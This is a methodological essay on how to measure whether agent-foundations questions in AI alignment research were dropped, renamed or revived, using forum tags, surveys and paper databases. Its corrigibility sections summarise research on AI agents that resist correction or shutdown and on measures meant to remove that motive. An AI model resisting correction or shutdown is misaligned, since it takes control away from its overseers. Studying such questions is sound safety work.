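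A question can also be solved without being revived. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of results on 372 open problems, from about 4,000 that it had given to a model. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. If mathematicians had neglected one of these problems for decades, the result could settle it without the problem attracting lasting attention again.

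For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check shows that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet done so.

A problem's status can also be more complicated than "open" or "solved". ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists 238 problems as open and 243 as open with some special cases solved. The other 19 include disputed claims and solutions under review. Part of a problem gets its own entry if it matters independently, which helps prevent false merges. Only 148 entries have separately dated status notes, and ProofAtlas warns that even a dated review does not mean anyone has checked the literature since. An old "open" label is therefore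 weak evidence that a little-mentioned problem is still unsolved.

Most fields have neither standard names for their questions nor an agreed test for an answer. Some mathematical problems have a test that can be automated. For example, a computer program can check any proposed solution to the problems in Epoch AI's *open problems* collection. A proved theorem also stays proved, as djbinder points out, whereas an apparent answer in experimental science may not last. Researchers long denied, wrongly, that the hormone inhibin existed.

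MICDE's *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems*, from the University of Michigan, attempts to give other sciences something similar. Each entry contains a question, its significance, the form an answer should take and a way to verify it. The registry has only a modest number of entries so far and is limited to questions whose decisive evidence already exists. It also records what is open now, not what researchers considered open in 1995. Finding that out would require reconstructing the questions and their status from old papers or from lists that experts made at the time.

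## Existing maps of alignment research

Several groups have mapped research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Agent foundations is the largest part of the field on one map and hardly appears on others, mostly because the groups searched different sources.

### A map from 2022

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered about 54 million words from forums, blogs, books, interviews and arXiv. They analysed the two largest sources that didn't overlap, which were 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers on alignment. They copied the Forum posts on one day in March 2022, leaving out only event announcements. They took the arXiv papers mainly from lists that other people had compiled.

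Kirchner and colleagues calculated an embedding of each document's title and abstract. For the many Forum posts without an abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs. An algorithm then sorted the documents into five clusters, and the researchers looked at who wrote most in each cluster before naming it.

| Cluster | Subject | Documents | Share by top five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 45% |
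| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | 25% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as large language models | 593 | 13% |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 29% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the move to advanced AI | 383 | 18% |

The last column gives upper limits, because it counts a document twice if two of the five wrote it together. The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the two sources contained 2,845 documents, so the foundations cluster's share of the corpus is either 31% or 35%, depending on which total is used. An appendix labels the same cluster "agent foundations".

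Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski account for up to 35% of the foundations cluster, so its yearly count could fall sharply if one of them took a job elsewhere. Armstrong is also among the five most prolific authors in three of the other clusters, so a drop in his foundations posts might only mean that he was working on human values for a while.

Most of the foundations documents came from the Forum, while the agent and tool clusters came mainly from arXiv. Forum posts are less formal than papers, so the algorithm may have separated the two partly by style. Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar texts need not share a method or a research agenda, and that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

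A study of abandonment would need the foundations cluster's share in each year, which Kirchner and colleagues plot without giving figures. They describe foundations research as the historical origin of the field, which suggests that its share was high at first and fell as other work grew. A falling share would not show that anyone had stopped working on foundations, because the number of documents rose from under 20 a year to over 400 between 2017 and 2022, and foundations research could have grown while losing share.

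### The decline that wasn't there

In Kirchner and colleagues' first plot of their data, the number of alignment papers on arXiv fell sharply after 2019, while Forum posts kept increasing. Someone who trusted the plot could have concluded that alignment researchers were abandoning formal papers for the Forum.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the papers seemed to disappear because of gaps in their own collection. They had started from a bibliography of alignment papers compiled in 2020. For later years, they added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading, but did so cautiously to limit irrelevant ones. The list was therefore least complete for the years in which the papers seemed to disappear.

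To look for missing papers, they built a classifier:

1. They took the 707 alignment papers and another 1,679 arXiv papers that these cited but that were not on the alignment list themselves.
2. They trained a program on the embeddings of 80% of these papers to tell the two groups apart.
3. They tested it on the other 20%. The area under the curve was 0.75, which means that if one picks a paper at random from each group, the program gives the alignment paper the higher score 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.
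4. They checked it on unfamiliar material. It rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics and accepted Forum posts.
5. They ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%.

This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. With them included, the decline disappeared, and alignment papers on arXiv increased as quickly as Forum posts.

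The new curve is weak evidence of how fast the field grew. With an area of 0.75, the classifier makes many errors, and Kirchner and colleagues chose the cut-off by looking at the scores and at individual papers. They do not report how many of the 4,621 papers really concern alignment. False matches could also create apparent growth. If the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated papers, and unrelated papers in the section rise from 5,000 to 10,000 a year, false matches rise from 250 to 500 even if alignment research does not grow. The date of the original bibliography is still reason enough to reject the apparent decline.

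The missing papers also distort the clusters' shares. Suppose that in one year the Forum has 300 posts, 100 of them on foundations, and arXiv has 300 alignment papers, 9 of them on foundations. The true share for foundations is 109 out of 600, or 18%. A collection with all the posts but only 100 of the papers, 3 of them on foundations, would put it at 103 out of 400, or 26%. Missing arXiv papers can therefore make applied work look abandoned and foundations research look more prominent than it is.

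This is a serious problem for any claim that researchers have abandoned a question. Kirchner and colleagues had reason to doubt their graph because Forum posts on the same subject were increasing quickly. With a small question, there would be no such clue. If a question has ten papers every year, and the corpus contains 90% of them at first and 20% later, the count falls from nine to two, which looks just like abandonment and would surprise nobody.

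One can test whether a corpus covers a topic evenly over time by checking it against an independently compiled list of relevant papers. If the corpus contains a much smaller proportion of the listed papers from the years when the topic declines, the decline is weak evidence that researchers abandoned the topic.

A classifier like this one would help less with agent foundations. It searched only one section of arXiv, and authors may file papers on logic or game theory in other sections. It was also trained on papers from the existing list, so it would be more likely to miss an old question that had returned in new vocabulary.

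### The Shallow Reviews

Since 2023, a small team has published a yearly inventory of AI safety research, written mostly by hand. In the first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), an author signing as Gavin complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". He listed an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He expected the review to contain more than ten inaccurate claims.

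An appendix called "Graveyard" lists lines of work that had ended or changed, and it shows how much an expert can add to a count of papers:

- Logical inductors, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, appear with no successor.
- Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge, had been renamed "critiques", among other things.
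- Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, was "not dead", because nearly all work on large language models now fitted the description.
- Quantilizers appear as inactive too. A quantilizer is an AI that chooses at random among its better options instead of always taking the best one. But the main list includes current work on getting AI to settle for good enough results, which is the problem quantilizers were meant to solve. People had dropped the method and kept the question.

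By 2025, debate again had its own entry under its old name, with six papers or posts. An observer who followed only the names would have recorded an abandonment and a revival within two years, although people had been working on the idea throughout.

Gavin also writes that the active agendas had changed completely in the previous five years, except at the level of vague headings such as "ontology identification" (working out how an AI represents the world). Turnover therefore depends on how finely one divides the field, as it does in other sciences.

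Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition, covers the year to the end of November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into some 70 agendas. The authors spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of them. According to the project's *Methodology* page, an agenda can span many papers and organisations, which may be linked by a similar method, a similar aim or the same leaders. An agenda is therefore broader than a research question, and it can end because its leader leaves.

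Theoretical work appears in both the first and third editions. These editions recorded different things, so comparing them can show whether a line of work was active but not whether it grew.

| Line of work | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds learn the same concepts) | Active, perhaps 2 people | 10 outputs |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them) | Active, 2 people | 6 outputs |
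| Formal theory of corrigibility (whether an AI accepts correction and shutdown) | Active, 3 people, no outputs named | 10 outputs |
| Heuristic explanations of what neural networks do | Active, nothing public | 5 outputs |
| Decision theory | One line in an appendix | Part of "agent foundations", which has 10 outputs |

The apparent revival of decision theory mainly reflects the editors' rearrangement of their categories. Continuing work can also look abandoned. The 2023 edition has a theory entry on using causal models to understand agents, with Tom Everitt among its names. The 2025 edition mentions a Causal Incentives Working Group and Everitt under Google DeepMind. Someone who compared only the theory sections would think the work had stopped.

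Small projects are harder to trace. The 2023 entries included one person's work on AI predictions that influence the events they predict, and two people's work on defining disempowerment mathematically. Neither has its own entry in 2025. The projects may have ended, or the editors may have merged them into larger entries, since they say they now organise agendas more by type of solution and less around well-known individuals.

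The nine entries in the 2025 theory section list 65 outputs in total, about 8% of the 800 links. A single entry, on attacking current AI models to expose their faults, lists 57. The shares are rough because the same paper can appear under several agendas. The 2023 edition has no comparable counts, so these inventories can't show whether theory's share has fallen.

Even the total number of links is a poor measure of growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would have grown to only about 290 in two years, so most of the increase must come from a more thorough search.

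That search covered every Alignment Forum post, LessWrong posts about AI, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. The first three sources help it find work on agent foundations, because many papers in that field would not contain any of those phrases. It could still miss a mathematics paper that revived an old question if the author was not one of the 120.

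The team also tried to automate the work. A program collected over 3,000 links and a language model filtered them, but the process systematically missed papers, so people reviewed and reclassified the filtered links. Automated clustering "wasn't very good", and asking an AI to revise the categories to fit the papers didn't work well either. Kirchner and colleagues had been satisfied with clustering, but they wanted only five groups. Dividing a field into 70 agendas is much harder, and a study of individual questions would need even finer divisions.

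Some errors still got through. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose research has an entry in the 2025 edition, reported that all three of its listed outputs had invented titles, although the links led to real work. A fourth item, a critique of the company's approach, did not seem to exist, and its web address contained placeholder text. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the errors, and the team had used language models to extract details from web pages and format the entries. A program that matched papers by title would not have found any of the four items.

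Nobody knows how common such errors are in the other entries. The AE Studio errors were found because someone read an entry about their own work. Mistakes about an abandoned agenda are probably less likely to be noticed, because nobody is working on it any more.

The inventories list active agendas with no visible results separately from those known to have stopped, a distinction that publication counts cannot show. The team made it by asking people whether agendas without visible results were still active. Conjecture, a company that had an estimated 11 people working in 2023 on AI that imitates human reasoning, is listed in 2025 as active but without public output. A count of its papers for that year would be zero whether the work was continuing or had stopped. The team warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against its relevance, so a missing entry is much weaker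 evidence of abandonment than a listing among the stopped agendas.

The website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), also groups agendas by the problem they might help solve. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, and six to the problem that an AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown. It files only two agendas under corrigibility, so an index by problem finds work that an index by agenda name would miss. But the links are the authors' best guesses about what each agenda could achieve, and the researchers working on it may have other aims.

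### What database searches find

Other surveys of AI safety start from bibliographic databases or conference proceedings. These surveys are easier to repeat than an expert's inventory, but they include almost no work on agent foundations.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, the Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They found a significant increase in research from 2015, driven mainly by work on making AI decisions understandable. They wrote a separate query for each area and adjusted it until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. This method ensures high precision but does not measure recall. It also favours areas with a distinctive vocabulary, and they left out research on whether AI systems can be verified because no query gave clean results.

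Agent foundations presents the same difficulty because "agent", "decision" and "logic" are common words in many fields. The closest query in the study requires "AI", "risk" and either "corrigibility" or "interruptibility". No query includes terms for decision theory or reasoning under logical uncertainty. Yet the study cites a research agenda with "Agent foundations" in its title, so its authors knew of the subject.

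*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched titles, abstracts and keywords in the Web of Science and Scopus up to November 2023. To match, a paper needed a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about building or running a system, such as "model" or "data". The databases returned 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added 117 more. After reading the papers from both sources, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383.

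Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they found into eight types of risk. The largest group concerns noisy data and outliers, as one would expect given that "robust" was a search term. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", includes corrigibility and agents that modify themselves, both classic subjects of agent foundations. They conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering. This fairly describes the papers in their sample, but their search left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the less conventional work appears. They acknowledge that a comprehensive study would have to include both sites.

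Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to select 11,831 papers, then used a language model to narrow these to 6,442. Their main finding is that 83% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "corrigibility", "shutdown problem" and "power-seeking", but not "agent foundations" or "decision theory". In a test, they found 91% of known safety papers. This figure is probably too high for unusual subjects, because the test papers came from the same surveys used to choose the keywords. A subject that those surveys neglected would be missing from both the keywords and the test. The study also excludes arXiv and everything before 2020, so it could not show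 a decline in agent foundations that began earlier.

Some samples of alignment research leave out agent foundations. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) plans to examine at least 30 alignment papers from four areas: training with human feedback, safety testing, the inner workings of neural networks, and robustness. A pilot with ten papers found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. None of the four areas is theoretical, so this result can't be extended to agent foundations, whose proofs need a different kind of checking from experiments.

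Three invented documents show how much depends on these choices. One is a Forum post about how an agent should predict copies of itself. Another is a philosophy paper on decision theory that never mentions AI. The third is a conference paper on corrigibility in AI. Ignoring publication dates, the searches would probably treat them as follows:

| Search | Forum post | Philosophy paper | Conference paper |
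|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, before the classifier | Found | Found if on arXiv and in a bibliography | Found if on arXiv and in a bibliography |
| Arb Research | Found | Found if by a listed researcher or spotted by hand | Found if on arXiv with a phrase such as "AI safety" |
| Juric and colleagues | Missed | Missed | Found if it mentions risk |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Missed | Missed | Found if it mentions safety, robustness or alignment |
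| Roytburg and Miller | Missed | Missed | Found if at one of the 12 conferences |

The database studies could record a topic as new if someone turned their year-old Forum post into a conference paper, and would record a topic as ended if someone moved the same work from conference papers to the Forum.

Adding more sources would fix much of this, but not all. Juric and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on agent foundations, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research. A drop in publications after such a decision could look like abandonment in all of these maps, even if MIRI's researchers were still working on the same questions.

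## Tracking agent-foundations questions across forum posts and machine-learning papers

The design proposed here would track agent-foundations questions across both forum posts and papers, because a study that followed only one could mistake a change of venue for the end of a question. Nobody has carried out the design, but the public records already show where it would have problems.

The study would track four questions from MIRI's original research agenda and from *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant:

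- Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or refute?
- Decision theory for embedded agents: how should an agent choose when it is part of the world it reasons about, and other parts of that world can predict its choice?
- Trust in successors: how can an agent rely on a more capable version of itself whose reasoning it cannot check step by step?
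- Corrigibility: how can people build an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown?

### The four questions in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does, according to the Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* page. Posts on the problem go back to at least 2012. In 2016 Garrabrant and others proposed logical induction, which treats beliefs as prices in a prediction market. According to LessWrong's *Logical Induction* page, good beliefs are computationally hard to win bets against. People also call the theory "Garrabrant induction", and a 2017 conference paper on it has only "logical non-omniscience" in its title. In November 2025 Demski posted a two-part series called "Market Logic". Earlier that year, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) presented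 a learning algorithm built around a similar market.

The standard puzzle for embedded decision theory is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million only if a very accurate predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, tells an agent to follow the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, so it takes only the opaque box. Machine-learning papers call such situations "policy-dependent environments" or "Newcomb-like decision processes". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), accepted by a workshop at a 2026 reinforcement learning conference, presents an agent programmed to make the higher-paying choice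 in this problem. Recent LessWrong posts on the question include one on embedded agency from July 2025 and one on simulations in decision theory from February 2026.

In June 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong about how an agent can trust its successors, a problem he called "tiling agents". An agent that acts only on proofs would need a proof that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page calls this the Löbian obstacle. By 2015 the subject was also called "Vingean reflection". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with expected utility and sketches conditions under which agents using updateless decision theory would keep their properties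 over time. An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows all logical truths. A search of forums and paper archives would miss this follow-up because it appeared on a separate website.

Nate Soares introduced corrigibility to LessWrong as a research subfield in October 2014. Later work also uses the terms "interruptibility", "the shutdown problem" and "shutdownable agents". Corrigibility is by far the most active of the four questions, with 27 posts under LessWrong's *Corrigibility* tag in 2025 and 23 in 2026 up to early August, as well as several papers.

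Researchers are still writing about all four questions, but much of the evidence for the first three comes from a few connected people. Demski has written on all three, and Paul Rapoport co-wrote *Understanding Trust* and mentored the team that ran the Newcomb experiment. That experiment has 15 authors, 14 of whom took part through a mentoring programme, so a count of active authors would show a surge that came from one project.

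The questions also overlap. LessWrong's archive lists an August 2012 post that combined updateless decision theory with probabilities for logical statements. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* page links that subject to counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had gone differently), which are also needed in decision theory. The study would therefore count one document towards several questions where appropriate, and would never add the four counts together.

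### From a forum series to a conference paper

The agent in the Newcomb experiment uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy began to set out on the forum in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In a podcast interview, Filan (2021) and Kosoy discussed these posts and not Kosoy's three papers. The theory starts from the fact that an agent cannot hold an exact model of a world that contains the agent. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) connects this limitation to self-modifying agents and to problems in decision theory. According to the Alignment Forum's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, the theory also leads naturally to a form of updateless decision theory.

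Instead of one probability distribution, the agent holds a set of them, Ψ, and values each action by its worst case:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

Here f is the reward and E_μ[f] is its average under the distribution μ. Suppose a bet pays 10 with a probability that could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and the alternative is a guaranteed 4. The bet is worth 3 in the worst case, so the agent takes the 4. An agent that assumed the midpoint probability, 0.6, would value the bet at 6 and accept it.

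The formula comes from Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, which uses "robust" and "imprecise" in its main text instead of "infra-Bayesian". The same work appeared on the forum in April 2025 as *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. Kosoy's previous paper was titled "Imprecise multi-armed bandits" in the archive and "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits" on the forum. A search for "infra-Bayesian" would miss both papers, even though the theory still went by that name on the forum.

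Citations would not fill the gap, because none of the 27 references in Appel and Kosoy's paper is to a forum post. The forum post does link to the paper, so a program that collects outgoing links from posts would connect the two. There is also an indirect connection through Kosoy's "Forecasting using incomplete models", which the 2020 introduction discusses and the 2025 paper cites. Bibliographic coupling, which looks for shared references, could detect this connection, but only if the database had extracted the forum post's references.

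It is harder to tell whether the paper addresses the old question. Its main results concern regret, which is the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, compared with the best it could have guaranteed. For one type of problem, the paper improves the bound on regret over T episodes from one that grows as T^(2/3) to one that grows as T^(1/2), ignoring slowly growing factors. Over a million episodes, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000, before multiplying by other quantities. Learning theorists may cite the paper for this improvement even if they have no interest in agent foundations.

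However, the paper cites the 2017 work on logical non-omniscience as an inspiration for its market. The forum announcement describes the result as joining two theories that grew out of thinking about logical uncertainty, and adds that a fuller treatment would need a theory of how agents reason about their own thinking. A strict reader could say the paper only borrows a method from research on logical uncertainty, while a more lenient reader would count it as progress on the question. The study should report both verdicts. Either way, logical induction had a successor two years after the first Shallow Review listed it as inactive, with no successor.

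### A name that now covers several questions

Counting papers on corrigibility has the opposite problem because, as *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* observes, people in AI alignment use "corrigible" in many ways. According to LessWrong's tag page, the hard part is an agent's motives, since most goals give a capable agent a reason to resist changes to those goals. Researchers want an agent that has no such reason, not one that wants to resist but cannot.

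Two papers from 2025 clearly continue this work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) paraphrases the definition by Soares and colleagues, then proves corrigibility in a model where a person can switch an agent off and the agent sees only part of the situation. It also proves an upper limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour when the agent has learned its values imperfectly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes an agent's goal so that the agent pursues the reward it would expect if it could block updates at no cost, which means it gains nothing by blocking them. Hudson tested the idea in small grid worlds and, through prompts, on language models.

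The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) is more borderline. It treats corrigibility as a property of language-model agents that take instructions from developers, companies and users, and recommends measures such as training for shutdown and restricting access to oversight systems. Some of these measures would control an agent without changing its motives. But the survey also discusses how an agent can defer to legitimate authority without obeying malicious instructions, a question that hardly arises in the original setting of one agent and its programmers.

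*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) brings the term into political theory to discuss whether people could hold a far more capable authority to account. It acknowledges the old difficulty that a superintelligent agent would have to accept limits it could overcome, but it is mainly about government.

A search can also miss relevant work when a paper introduces a new term for an existing concept. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training language models to be corrigible above all else, but finds that the models already have distracting associations with the word "corrigibility", so it gives them a new synonym, "anapartistic". A search for "corrigibility" would miss any later experiment published using only the new word.

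Readers would have to check each of these papers against the written question, because a rising count for "corrigibility" could otherwise hide a decline in work on agents' motives.

### Which records link posts and papers

No single record covers links in both directions:

| Record | Links it can supply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Links from posts and comments to other posts, and from posts to papers | Citations of posts in papers |
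| arXiv | References in the text of each paper, including web addresses | No list of the papers that cite a given post |
| OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | Citations between works in their indexes | Posts that have no record of their own |
| Conference proceedings | References in accepted papers | Forum posts, workshop papers and rejected papers |

When a paper cites a forum post, the large open research indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar usually have no record to link the reference to, because posts normally lack a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper. How often either index creates a record for a post anyway is untested, but a pilot could check by taking 100 references to forum posts from papers and looking up each one in both indexes.

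Citations in the Newcomb experiment paper could cause other problems. Aryal and colleagues cite several forum posts by web address, and one address lacks the identifier that LessWrong gives each post. They also cite one work by "Diffractor and Kosoy" and another by "Appel". Diffractor is Appel's forum name, so a program would count one person as two. The study would need a handmade table matching forum names to real names.

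Links between posts are easier to collect but vary in meaning. LessWrong lists six incoming links for an August 2025 essay on why agent foundations is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Two come from copies of the same Shallow Review, so the six links represent at most five separate sources. One comes from an invitation to subscribe to a feed and another from a comment, and not all of the sources discuss the essay.

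The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which grew out of Kirchner and colleagues' collection, has 14,271 documents with fields for votes, comments, tags and, for some papers, references. Using it would save much of the downloading. But it includes only selected posts from LessWrong, so a post's absence from the dataset is not evidence that work stopped.

The study would also need independent lists of relevant work to check its coverage. Such lists are hard to obtain even for corrigibility. A researcher who had surveyed the subject in 2019 reported in *MIRI Corrigbility Agenda* that no up-to-date central reading list existed.

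### What the tag counts contain

The obvious way to start counting posts is by forum tag. The table gives the number of posts under three LessWrong tags, with the number that have at least 10 points in parentheses. Points are upvotes minus downvotes, with some users' votes counting for more. Decision theory is missing because its posts are spread across many tags.

| Year | Logical induction | Tiling agents | Corrigibility |
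|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 (7) | 2 (1) | 9 (9) |
| 2023 | 4 (2) | 1 (1) | 47 (36) |
| 2025 | 7 (3) | 5 (5) | 27 (18) |
| 2026, incomplete | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 23 (8) |

Logical induction may not have recovered completely by 2025, even though it had seven posts that year. Four of them have 6 points or fewer, with titles such as "Gödel Refute", and the other three are the two parts of "Market Logic" and the announcement of Appel and Kosoy's paper. The single post from 2026 is about an economic crisis.

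Counting only posts with at least 10 points would correct the 2025 count but distort those for earlier years. Of the five posts on logical induction from 2016 and 2017, four have between 4 and 6 points, and the cutoff would leave none from 2016, the year of the topic's main paper. Two of the four are by Garrabrant, including a proof about the set of logical inductors. Many older technical posts came from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site with fewer voters, whose contents moved to the new forum. One post under the tiling tag still has the author name "IAFF-User-4".

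Imported posts also make it unclear when the forum's record begins. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, but 7 of the 38 posts on logical induction and 6 of the 16 on tiling are older. LessWrong dates from 2009, and Yudkowsky seeded it with posts from a blog that began in 2006, according to the EA Forum. A study can use the older posts as evidence that people were working on a question, but it should not compare their yearly counts directly with those after 2018, because the site and its readers were different by then.

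People sometimes add tags long after publication. On LessWrong, the edit history of the "logical induction" tag shows that someone applied it to a 2017 post around 2021 and to a 2019 post around 2022. Another post had the tag in 2024 but was no longer on the tag's list by March 2026. Scores also change. The first post on the list had 147 points in an April 2025 copy of the page and 152 by March 2026. The study should therefore save a dated copy of all its data before counting anything.

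Duplicates are a smaller problem, but matching titles would not remove them all. The distillation of Jan Kulveit's views is on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Another post appears as "Effective Utopias for All" under one tag and "Effective Utopia & Startup Way There" under another, with the same author, publication time and number of comments, so its author evidently changed the title between the two copies of the lists. Two posts from 31 March and 1 April 2026 have nearly identical titles but different lengths, and are probably a draft and its revision. Post identifiers would catch the renamed post, but someone would have to read the two similarly titled posts to decide whether they are duplicates.

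### AI-written text

None of the corrigibility posts from 2018 had fewer than 10 points, compared with 23% in 2023, 33% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Text written by language models could explain much of the increase, since anyone can now produce a fluent post on a technical subject in minutes. However, the scores do not show whether a language model wrote a post, and more newcomers, stricter voters or careless tagging could have the same effect. Lack of time to collect votes is not a good explanation, because at least 10 of the 15 low-scoring posts from 2026 had been online for more than three months.

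If AI-written posts are common, they could make a dropped question look active or make a short lull appear to end in a sudden revival. Such posts can use all the expected terms and link to the founding texts, so keyword searches and link counts would include them. AI-written papers could cause the same distortion, although peer review should remove some of the worst cases.

The study should judge documents by whether they add an argument, a result or an experiment, rather than exclude every text that an AI system helped to write. Such systems now do real research, and a proof about logical uncertainty would be work on the question whether a person or an AI system found it. Two people could judge each document without seeing its authors, date or score. The study could then publish the count of all documents next to the count of those that passed. If the full count rises while the count of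 passing documents stays flat, the apparent revival is probably noise.

### How much a small count can show

Suppose that the number of posts on a question falls from 12 one year to 5 the next. If the underlying rate had not changed and the posts were independent, each of the 17 posts would be equally likely to fall in either year. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × (sum from k = 0 to 5 of C(17, k)) / 2^17 = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

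where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 17. So a fall of more than half would happen about one time in seven by chance. After a year with 12 posts, the count would have to drop to 3 before p fell below the usual threshold of 0.05. For logical induction, the fall from 7 to 3 posts with at least 10 points gives p ≈ 0.34, which is no evidence of a decline.

Real posts are not independent, which makes the problem worse. One author may publish a series of ten posts and then publish nothing for a year. If a single author wrote 8 of the 12 posts in the first year and 1 of the 5 in the second, everyone else wrote 4 in each year. The study should count each series once and repeat every comparison without the most prolific author.

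The tiling tag, for example, has no posts between August 2018 and March 2023, then eight by the end of 2025. Demski wrote four of the eight, all of which either seek funding or collaborators or announce lectures. Of the other four, only James Payor's "Working through a small tiling result" is obviously about the original problem. The apparent burst of research largely reflects one person leaving an employer and looking for colleagues. The 2023 peak for corrigibility may be partly artificial too, because a prize contest that year invited entries on the shutdown problem.

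Combining years makes a decline easier to detect. If a question had 36 posts in three years and then 15 in the next three, the same proportional fall would give p ≈ 0.005, though clusters of posts would still make this value too low. Making more comparisons raises the risk of a false positive. With four questions in two venues, there is up to a 34% chance that at least one of eight independent comparisons will give p < 0.05 when nothing has changed.

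### How long a silence should last

Studies of sleeping beauties often require ten years of neglect. The Alignment Forum has existed for only eight, so no question can meet that standard there. A question that people discussed until the end of 2020 and then dropped would not qualify until the end of 2030. Adding older LessWrong posts and papers makes a ten-year gap possible, but it combines periods with very different numbers of writers.

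Five years would be a more practical threshold for this field, though still an arbitrary one. For example, the gap in posts under the tiling tag lasted just over four and a half years, so the question would count as dormant under a four-year threshold but not a five-year one. The beauty coefficient could not resolve this, because it can miss work that was popular before it was neglected. The study should report the length of each gap and show how its conclusions change with thresholds of three, four, five and seven years.

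### Proposed decision rules

A document qualifies if both readers judge that it addresses one of the four written questions and adds something to it. Documents that share an author count as coming from one group.

| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Dropped | No qualifying document in either venue for five years, no accepted answer, and former authors now working on other problems |
| Renamed | At least three qualifying documents under a new name, from at least two groups, that cite or link to the old work |
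| Absorbed | Later documents regularly rely on an answer, with or without citing it, and none in five years treats the question as open |
| Revived | Five years without qualifying documents, then at least one a year for three years, from at least two groups, with a rising share of the corpus and clear knowledge of the old work |
| Continuing | Qualifying documents with no gap of five years |
| Undetermined | Anything else |

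A question can be both renamed and revived. The researchers would set the rules and save the data before anyone judged the documents, as Gracia did for forecasts of emerging topics. Programs could suggest reworded versions of a question, but people would make the final decision on which ones match.

The test for renaming gives the wrong result for infra-Bayesianism. The "imprecise" and "robust" papers fail it because there are only two of them and Kosoy is an author of both, yet the forum announcement states explicitly that the work is the same. In a field this small, a clear statement by the authors should be enough to establish a change of name. Requiring several groups makes more sense for a revival, which is a claim about a community.

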